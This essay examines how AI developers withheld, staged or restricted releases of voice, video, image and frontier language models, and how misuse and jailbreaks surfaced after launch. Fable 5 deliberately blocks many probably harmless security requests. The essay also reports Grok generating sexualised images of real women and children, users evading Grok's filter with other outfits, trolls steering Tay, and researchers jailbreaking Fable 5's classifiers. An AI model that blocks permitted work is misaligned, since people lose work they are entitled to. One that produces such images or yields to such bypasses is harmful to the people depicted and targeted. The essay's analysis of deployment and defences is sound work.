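Microsoft described VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (January 2023) but did not release the model. In the paper's listening test, people rated how closely recordings resembled a given speaker. Speech that VALL-E generated from a three-second sample of the speaker scored 3.81 out of 5, while genuine recordings scored 4.29. In one short paragraph on misuse, the researchers warn that people could use the system to impersonate somebody or fool voice identification, and say that it is possible to build a detector, but they name no conditions for release.

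In June 2024 *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that VALL-E's successor matched human speech on two standard test sets. For any use on real people's voices, it recommended a way for the speaker to approve the use and a model to detect synthetic speech. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* page describes VALL-E 2 as purely a research project that the company has no plans to put in a product or open to the public.

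However, Microsoft had already begun offering customers a similar service, Personal Voice, as a preview in November 2023. Microsoft said it could copy a user's voice from one minute of speech and use it in 100 languages. Microsoft's current model, MAI-Voice-2, needs 5 to 60 seconds. Customers must apply for access to cloning and upload a recorded statement of consent, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*.

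Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) says that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible". It backs its quality claims with 2,222 listening comparisons, in which people preferred the synthetic speech 45.5% of the time and a real recording 44%. It gives no comparable results for attempts to get past the consent check. Withholding VALL-E delayed that one model, but approved customers still got voice cloning under other product names.

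Microsoft has not always been cautious with speech. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate conversations of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. It removed the code eleven days later, after discovering that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", though its *VibeVoice* page still linked to the model's weights in 2026. The open release exposed misuse that a research paper could not have, but other developers can learn very little from it because the page doesn't explain what the misuse was.

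When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, it withheld the model and code "at this time" because of the risk of misuse, and published audio samples and a paper instead. Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) named no conditions for changing that decision, and Meta doesn't appear to have released the model since.

Meta did offer some evidence about a defence, a classifier it had built to separate Voicebox's output from authentic speech, which it called "highly effective". But the paper, *Voicebox* (2023), reports that the classifier easily distinguished Voicebox's speech from original recordings and did much worse when the real recordings had been resynthesised, meaning converted into a compact representation and back into sound. This suggests that the classifier was partly detecting traces of the conversion. That would be a problem in practice, because a lot of authentic audio is processed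 in some way, and the classifier would flag it as fake.

Neither company could learn about misuse from the public, since the public had no access. But withholding a model while publishing samples can still help defenders. *CodecFake* (2024) tested detectors on speech from VALL-E and related systems, which generate the codes that an audio codec (a program that compresses sound) turns back into speech. Detectors trained on older kinds of synthetic speech did poorly. After training on a new collection of codec-based speech, the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.4% on VALL-E's output, meaning that when it was set to misclassify real and fake clips at the same rate, it got 0.4% of each wrong.

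This is the best evidence about these withheld speech models that delay can help defences. The researchers learned that existing detectors were out of date and how to improve them, without needing VALL-E to be on sale. But the result comes from research recordings, and I expect a cloned voice on a bad phone line to be harder to detect.

Withholding VALL-E also hindered research, and it didn't keep the method secret. Meta left VALL-E out of its listening tests because the model was unavailable. To compare speeds, Meta's researchers built their own version from Microsoft's description and checked the result with VALL-E's creators, all within five months of the original paper. Reproducing the model this way was possible for another large laboratory but not for a fraudster.

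### Sora and Veo

OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and gave access to red-teamers and a group of artists, designers and filmmakers. It launched a faster version to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, though not at first in the European Union or the United Kingdom.

The system card that OpenAI published at launch describes what the company had learned. Between September and December, red-teamers in nine countries generated more than 15,000 videos while looking for ways around the safeguards. Over 300 early users in more than 60 countries made over 500,000 requests. OpenAI's main published example of what it learned from the artists is that visible watermarks got in the way of their work, so it let some paying users download videos without them but kept hidden data about each video's origin.

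This feedback on the product was useful, and was what one would expect from invited artists, but it led OpenAI to relax a protection. OpenAI said the early programme had also helped it identify potential misuse, but gave no rates or breakdown comparable to the figures it had published for DALL-E 2.

In November 2024 a group of the artists testing Sora opened it to the public through a page on Hugging Face. They complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they needed its approval to share their videos. OpenAI suspended early access within hours. If testers need permission to show what a system does, outsiders will hear less about its faults.

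At launch, OpenAI limited Sora's riskiest function, making new videos from uploaded pictures or videos of people, to a small share of users. It also blocked sexual deepfakes. It said it would monitor this smaller group closely and adjust its approach as it learned. This was a better way to learn about impersonation than the artists' preview, because it gave the relevant function to ordinary paying customers. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 and changed its approach to real people's likenesses again.

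Google released its video generator, Veo, more gradually. It announced Veo in May 2024 and offered it to selected creators, with a waiting list for others. Some business customers got a private preview that December. In April 2025 Google gave Veo 2 to subscribers of its paid Gemini plan, and in May it launched Veo 3 for American subscribers to its most expensive plan. It then extended Veo 3 to other plans and countries. By the end of July, business customers could get Veo 3 without an invitation.

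Google also put invisible watermarks in the videos, but it doesn't appear to have published what misuse its early users attempted. It is hard to say how much of this staging was for safety, because video takes a lot of computing power, and a company short of capacity would also start with a waiting list and then open access to the customers who pay most.

### Open-weight video and sexual deepfakes

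In December 2025, Kamachee and colleagues published an analysis, since updated, of sexual deepfakes and open-weight video generators, which developers had not held back. They started with ten families of general-purpose models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They counted how often each name came up in six Reddit communities, on Civitai (a site where people share modified models) and on an archive of Civitai's content, then compared each model's share of the sexual material with its share of everything else.

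Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16% of the ordinary search results on Reddit but 40% of the sexual ones. On Civitai it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its large share of sexual videos there mostly reflects its popularity. The study uses sexual content in general as a proxy for content made without consent, because searches can't establish whether the person shown had consented.

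The team then read the developers' technical reports for any mention of protections, and wrote to all ten developers. Only one replied, briefly.

| Protection | Developers, out of ten, that reported anything about it |
|---|---:|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | 2 |
| Further training to suppress the ability or resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing whether the model makes sexual content | 2 |
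| Staged deployment | 0 |
| A licence that mentions non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

The two rows with a count of 2 both include CogVideoX's developer, which answered by email. The team read only English-language reports, and some of the developers work mainly in other languages. A developer may also have run a private trial without writing about it. Still, if none of the ten mentions a trial, they haven't shared any lessons from one.

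Kamachee and colleagues recommend that developers who can afford it offer a hosted version first, including a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. The developer could then see how people modify the model, which it can't learn from an ordinary hosted trial. This matters because modified versions are a major source of the abuse. None of the ten developers reported testing what its model would do after someone had fine-tuned it for harm.

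A trial only helps if the developer looks for the right problem and fixes it before publishing the weights. Stability AI held a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but didn't report any red-teaming for sexual deepfakes. The model came with a filter that users could switch off by editing the code. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual images of particular people at scale. Hosting alone doesn't prevent such misuse, as the abuse of xAI's Grok in late 2025 showed.

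Later versions of Stable Diffusion suggest that developers could use a delay to filter training data. Stability AI filtered adult material out of the training data for version 2, and searches for sexual images on Civitai returned 128 results for it, compared with at least 179,345 for version 1. Part of that difference arose because many users disliked version 2 and abandoned it. A fairer comparison is the ratio of sexual to ordinary models that people built on each version, which was 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for version 1. This gap is much smaller, but it probably understates the effect of the filtering, since some users abandoned version 2 because of it.

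## What happened when misuse appeared after launch?

Microsoft and Meta withheld their voice cloners because they expected abuse. Other developers launched first and dealt with abuse when it appeared. A developer that finds abuse after launch can withdraw the product, disable one function, restrict it to paying or verified users, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. The choice affects how much misuse continues and how much anyone can learn about it afterwards.

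An early case was Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so strangers could influence how the bot talked. Trolls soon got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The company apologised that Friday, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

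Microsoft's apology for Tay contains an early version of the case for iterative deployment. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that the company could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", as quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*. He added that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and the bot tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

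Withdrawing Tay stopped the abuse almost at once. The decision was easy, since Tay was a research project and few people probably depended on it. But it also ended the experiment, so Microsoft could study one day of conversations but couldn't find out whether a repaired Tay would resist the same trolls.

### ElevenLabs' voice tool

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice cloning tool, which let even free users create custom voices. On Sunday 29 January, members of the forum 4chan posted clips in which imitations of celebrities, including Emma Watson and Joe Rogan, made racist and other abusive remarks, Vice reported. The next day ElevenLabs said it had found "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reports that the tool had been released only days earlier.

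By Wednesday ElevenLabs had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio, and ban accounts that people reported for harmful content. The Verge reported the changes in an update to its original story, *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). The company responded quickly, in three days, and the pressure seems to have come from bad publicity and its own monitoring rather than from any regulator.

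It is much harder to say whether misuse fell, because ElevenLabs gave no details of the cases it had found. Charging for custom voices probably deterred pranksters, but it would have done less to stop somebody with a definite purpose. In October 2023 the voice actor Allegra Clark discovered that someone had cloned her voice and used it in a sexually explicit scene. ElevenLabs did not give her a satisfactory response, according to OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023). One case can't establish a rate, but it illustrates a gap in the January measures. A payment card helps to identify the customer but doesn't show whether the person on the recording agreed to the cloning.

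OpenAI's later Custom Voices product addresses that gap with a recorded consent statement. The "no-go voice list" that OpenAI proposed in 2024 would also have caught many of the 4chan clips, which were mostly of celebrities. Other developers could learn both lessons from ElevenLabs' experience without going through the same misuse themselves.

### Sora 2 and the likenesses of the dead

OpenAI launched Sora 2 as an invitation-only social app in autumn 2025. The app reached a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Some of those people may have been waiting for an invitation, but the app clearly had far more users than the 300 or so early users of the first Sora.

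Users made realistic videos of dead public figures, including the actor Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr. In some videos, King appeared to use racist language. CP24 (2025) reported that OpenAI "paused" videos of King on 16 October, a few weeks after the launch. OpenAI said it would strengthen its safeguards for historical figures and that representatives of other public figures could ask it to exclude those figures.

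Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice contacted OpenAI on behalf of his estate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* adds that OpenAI paused the depictions only after this request. OpenAI had records of every video its users made, so it hardly needed the King family to tell it that the videos existed, but the family's complaint was hard to ignore.

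The pause presumably stopped most new King videos on Sora, but it didn't remove copies already posted elsewhere. OpenAI gave no figures for misuse of other likenesses. Under an opt-out system, OpenAI mainly hears from families who know about the videos and have somebody to negotiate for them. Dawn's *OpenAI halts Sora 2 from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) noted that other families were complaining at the time, but a person with no famous relatives and no estate would have more trouble getting the company's attention.

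OpenAI had been restricting images of public figures since DALL-E 2, so it can't have been surprised that people wanted to make them. It may have been less sure which ones to allow. A satirical video of a long-dead president has some value as speech, and OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures even as it gave way. Public reaction is relevant evidence about which depictions to allow, though not about whether a filter works. OpenAI could still have consulted the King estate before the launch.

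### Grok and the flood of January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It has a public account on X and answers requests in the threads where users make them. Desmarais (2026) reported that in summer 2025 xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, Grok gained a function that let users alter photographs, including ones other people had posted, by typing a request.

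Users were soon asking Grok to undress women in photos. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, she found that strangers were telling Grok to show her in a bikini (Vicens and Satter, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*, 2026). Musk had drawn attention to the function on 31 December by sharing a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

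Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, also counted images of men and children and estimated just over 3 million. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases in the sample, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

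Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok's output was public. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January while Grok was still producing such images in large numbers, found that 53% of more than 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal attire. By then, French and Indian authorities had already made demands of X, according to a Futurism timeline.

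X imposed its first restriction on 8 January, when it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but said it also proved that X could move quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation. Two days later X announced a filter to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The filter applied to paying users too, as DW reported. X also said it would block some image generation in places where the content was illegal.

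X took eight days from the start of the surge to impose the paywall, and two weeks to announce the filter. On the lower of the two estimates, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so even a one-day delay was harmful, although the response sounds quick by the standards of product safety. Even after these changes, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, and some that X had removed remained available through their direct addresses, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

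### Did misuse of Grok fall?

Misuse through Grok's public account fell sharply. Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in a new sample from 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of images showed people in minimal attire. Most of this sample predates X's announcement of the filter, so either X had started filtering before the announcement or the paywall had changed who was requesting images.

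The filter also missed requests similar to those it blocked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The filter didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot itself, using clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They often told Grok that the person in the picture had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

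The best later evidence comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), for which Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged those in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it, and a human annotator checked each one. This left 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the rate is 2.94%.

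The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that abuse fell by that much. AI Forensics counted everybody in minimal attire, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues also left out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules. Even 3% matters on a service this large. If Grok's public output had returned to its pre-surge level of about 35,000 images a day, 3% would be roughly 1,000 images a day.

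People seem to have found ways around the filter. Only 5.2% of the cases involved putting someone in swimwear, the example X had used when it announced the block, while 54.1% involved other sexualised outfits, such as maid costumes and bunny suits. Many users made a series of small edits. Nobody has the same breakdown for early January, so it isn't certain that users switched because of the filter.

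Fontana and colleagues also found that 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and that the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. If X had closed those nine accounts, it might have prevented a good deal of the abuse in the sample. X could have found these users from its own records.

Sexualised images of famous women were still available on Grok months after X's promises, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Deepfake expert Henry Ajder acknowledges in the article that xAI has made some changes, but he thinks Grok still falls short of other mainstream tools.

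### The official inquiries

Regulators have been much slower than the companies. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it had not issued a provisional finding when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October. In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. By then it had also found an unrelated fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, which X fixed immediately.

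In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom also announced its own tests of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled. Tests like these can produce evidence that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to disclose. But a case against X alone is poorly suited to a problem that had partly moved to Grok's separate app and website.

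Ofcom seems to agree that it lacks a quick remedy. It can ask a court to cut off a service's payments or block access to it. But Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in *Online Safety Act* (2026) that this process doesn't allow "particularly speedy action". The letter suggests a new power to order interim measures in urgent cases.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, and it was still open in early December. Vergnolle argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that European law already required X to assess such risks in advance. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". A separate European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week Vergnolle's article was published.

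### What each response leaves people able to observe

| Response | Example | How soon | What people could learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the product | Tay | Within a day of launch | Microsoft could study old conversations, but not test a repair on the public |
| Disable a function | King's likeness on Sora 2 | A few weeks after launch | OpenAI could count blocked attempts, but not see what users would have made |
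| Restrict to paying users | ElevenLabs | Three days after the 4chan clips | The company could link misuse to a paying customer |
| Restrict to paying users | Grok's account on X | Eight days after the surge began | X could compare paying users with the earlier public |
| Add a filter | Grok's account on X | Two weeks after the surge began | X and outsiders could study how people got around it |

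These categories overlap a little. For example, OpenAI probably enforced its pause on King with a filter, but the effect was to remove one subject altogether. Developers of popular products rarely choose full withdrawal, and the suspension of Fable 5 was the US government's decision.

A filter can produce the most new evidence because the product stays in use and people keep trying to defeat the filter, but someone has to review their attempts. If X had read what users typed after it blocked bikinis, it would have found the requests for bunny suits. A paywall is less informative. It reduces the number of people who can misuse a function and makes them easier to identify, but those who pay can still do everything they could before. A fall in the number of images after a paywall is therefore weak evidence that the system has become safer.

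Some changes mostly reduce what outsiders can see. When abuse moves from Grok's public account to its private app, xAI still has the records, but researchers can no longer count the images, and the women in them may never find out. IBTimes UK reports that Grok's platform hides timestamps and keeps images private by default. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that, according to the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, X blocked its research into sexualised images there. A developer could use measures like these to end a public scandal without changing much about what its system does.

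The change can still help victims, because an image that one man keeps on his phone generally does less damage than one that appears under a woman's own photograph, where her friends and employer can see it. But a drop in public images doesn't prove that misuse has fallen by the same amount.

### Was the evidence worth having?

One can read these cases as examples of iterative deployment working. As Lee wrote about Tay, nobody can foresee everything, and each company changed its product within weeks of the first bad publicity. ElevenLabs, for example, was a small company that found its tool was too easy to abuse and tightened access in three days.

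This reading is hard to defend for Grok. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had warned xAI in August 2025 that Grok was in effect a "nudification" tool waiting for someone to exploit it, according to Deepfake Watch. Websites for undressing people were already common enough that researchers had published a study of 20 popular ones. Other companies' chatbots refused the Reuters prompts, so the necessary safeguard was known and not especially difficult to build. Vergnolle cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company with so few safety staff isn't well placed to learn from whatever misuse a launch exposes.

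Even if xAI had wanted evidence from real users, a tiny trial could have provided it. In a sample taken after the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues found that 4.2% of the people who had Grok make an image were involved in at least one confirmed case. At that rate, a random group of 100 users would have about a 99% chance of including at least one such person. The women in the pictures still would not have agreed to take part, but far fewer women would have been affected.

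The launch taught people some things that a trial of 100 users could not. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser used to need a special tool, a photograph of the victim, and somewhere to publish the result, and that Grok on X combined all three in a single public reply. Researchers now have a measure of how much that convenience matters and how far one post from Musk could raise demand. These findings are useful to regulators and other social networks, but they were much less useful to xAI in deciding whether to launch without a filter, because Grok needed one whether users were going to make 300,000 images or 4 million.

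## How were the strongest models of 2026 released in stages?

xAI gave the public Grok's photo editing without an adequate filter and restricted it afterwards. That April, Anthropic had a model that it thought too good at hacking to sell, and it took nine weeks to work up to a public release of a model in the same class. OpenAI and Google also restricted their strongest models at first, but only for about two weeks.

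### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for withholding the model from general sale. On 7 April the company gave it to the members of Project Glasswing, who were allowed to use it only for cybersecurity.

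Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, did not require the restriction, and no published rule set when the restriction would end. Anthropic had said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse", but this standard does not specify how reliable the safeguards must be.

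A small group outside the programme got access on the first day. Its members, who talked on a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an outside contractor for Anthropic, and that the guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

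The leak was less serious than the leak of Meta's LLaMA because nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. But a restricted release limits exposure only if the developer knows who the early users are. These users had not agreed to Glasswing's terms, and they had two weeks in which they could have attempted an attack. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was looking into "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it heard about the group from outside rather than from its own monitoring.

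### Opus 4.7 as a rehearsal

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the weaker model on which it wanted to test its new classifiers for hacking requests. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills during training.

Anthropic has published very little about what it learned. When it launched Fable 5 less than eight weeks later, it said it had been improving its safeguards over the previous few months and described the new classifiers as an extension of earlier ones with wider coverage. But neither that announcement nor the company's longer account of the safeguards three weeks later includes any findings from Opus 4.7's use. Anthropic didn't say how many requests the classifiers had blocked on Opus 4.7, how many of those were harmless, or what attackers had tried.

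Anthropic may well have learned a good deal in private. One of its outside testers found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful hacking requests the most robust of any model it had tried, including Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The safeguards had improved between April and June, but Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from watching how customers used Opus 4.7.

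Testing safeguards on a weaker model first can show fairly well which harmless requests the classifiers block by mistake, but it is a poor guide to how the most determined attackers will behave. Anthropic expects criminals to work hard at getting past the safeguards on a Mythos-class model because its help is so valuable to them. They had much less reason to attack the safeguards on Opus 4.7.

### The safeguards on Fable 5

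On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. Anthropic removed some of these from Mythos 5, which it offered only to a few trusted partners, starting with the members of Glasswing. Anthropic also planned a trusted access programme for biologists, who would get a model without the biology safeguards but still with the hacking ones.

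Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive because a customer with a harmless question still gets an answer from a good model, so Anthropic can block more than it otherwise could. However, attackers can also learn from the notice, immediately, which requests set off the classifier.

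Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 refuse many computer security requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are ambiguous or clearly harmful. A request to find vulnerabilities in a program, for example, is ambiguous because attackers and defenders both make it. Anthropic calls the extra blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

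The margin is meant to absorb mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, which was unlikely to be dangerous anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic accepts that people will find some jailbreaks and tries to ensure that most are minor.

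The broad blocks on Fable 5 are weak evidence about how much Anthropic learned from releasing Opus 4.7 first. Anthropic may have chosen them because it still couldn't reliably tell attackers from defenders, or because the same mistake would do more harm with a stronger model.

Broad blocking also makes the classifiers' records harder to use as evidence about misuse. Suppose people start 10 million sessions a day, the classifiers trigger in 5% of them, and one session in 100,000 is a real attempt at a cyberattack. The classifiers would flag 500,000 sessions a day, and at most 100 of those, or one in 5,000, would be real attempts. Anthropic would have to search for them among hundreds of thousands of sessions blocked by mistake.

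This is probably part of the reason Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through other companies' cloud services. It has promised not to train on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. With a month of records, investigators have a better chance of catching attackers who split a project into innocent-looking requests. Anthropic admits that the rule hurts its relations with customers, which is some evidence that it values the information.

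Before the launch, Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short first session. Attackers would have far more than 1,000 hours after the launch. Anthropic's stated goal was to make a universal jailbreak slow and expensive enough that it could catch the attacker first.

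Anthropic became more cautious about biology between April and June. In April it judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of somebody using Mythos Preview to create a new biological or chemical weapon would stay low even after a general release. In June it blocked most biology and chemistry questions on Fable 5. One reason was a test in which the new models beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect a simple virus used in gene therapy. The company also said it had "reason for concern" about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, but didn't give the reason. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it had seen such groups trying, which would be the kind of evidence iterative deployment is meant to produce.

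### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it couldn't block only foreign nationals and switched off both models for everyone.

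The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers and a member of Glasswing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak reached into the safety margin but did not get past it. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks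 would prevent almost all new releases, because no company knows how to stop every one. Anthropic does think that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

The government explained much less, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. They had been worried since the spring. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth in the claim.

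The order is easier to understand from that point of view. Anthropic had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous to sell. In June it sold one, relying on safeguards to make it safe, and researchers got past some of them within days. An official who couldn't judge how far the technique might reach had a reason to stop the model first and investigate afterwards, since Anthropic could switch it back on later.

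Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw any factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports his comments and adds that a broad group of experts had criticised the government.

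The comparison with weaker models is the most useful evidence in this dispute. A jailbreak adds little danger if it only makes a strong model perform tasks that weaker ones perform for anybody. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Stamos reached much the same view. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether somebody could have extended the technique to more serious tasks. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they had reached that view of the original safeguards by 12 June, the order went against the judgement of the government's own specialists, but Anthropic doesn't say when they did the tests.

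All of this evidence came from researchers looking for weaknesses, not from a criminal using Fable 5. In principle, they could have found this weakness in a private trial. Anthropic had worked with the US government to attack the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that testing hadn't led the government to object.

### The return of Fable 5

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, approving access on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic knew who would be using it. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

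Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, programmers face these extra interruptions to block a technique that exposed nothing dangerous. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests.

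The suspension also led to a proposal for grading jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

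Amazon's technique would presumably score very low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a known jailbreak was serious and had no common way to settle it. Under the draft, Anthropic would start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them, but the draft sets no score at which Anthropic would withdraw a model.

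Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report security flaws, so that researchers can send it jailbreaks for Fable 5. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. If Anthropic keeps the last promise, at least one outside body will see evidence about misuse that the company has so far mostly kept to itself.

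### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

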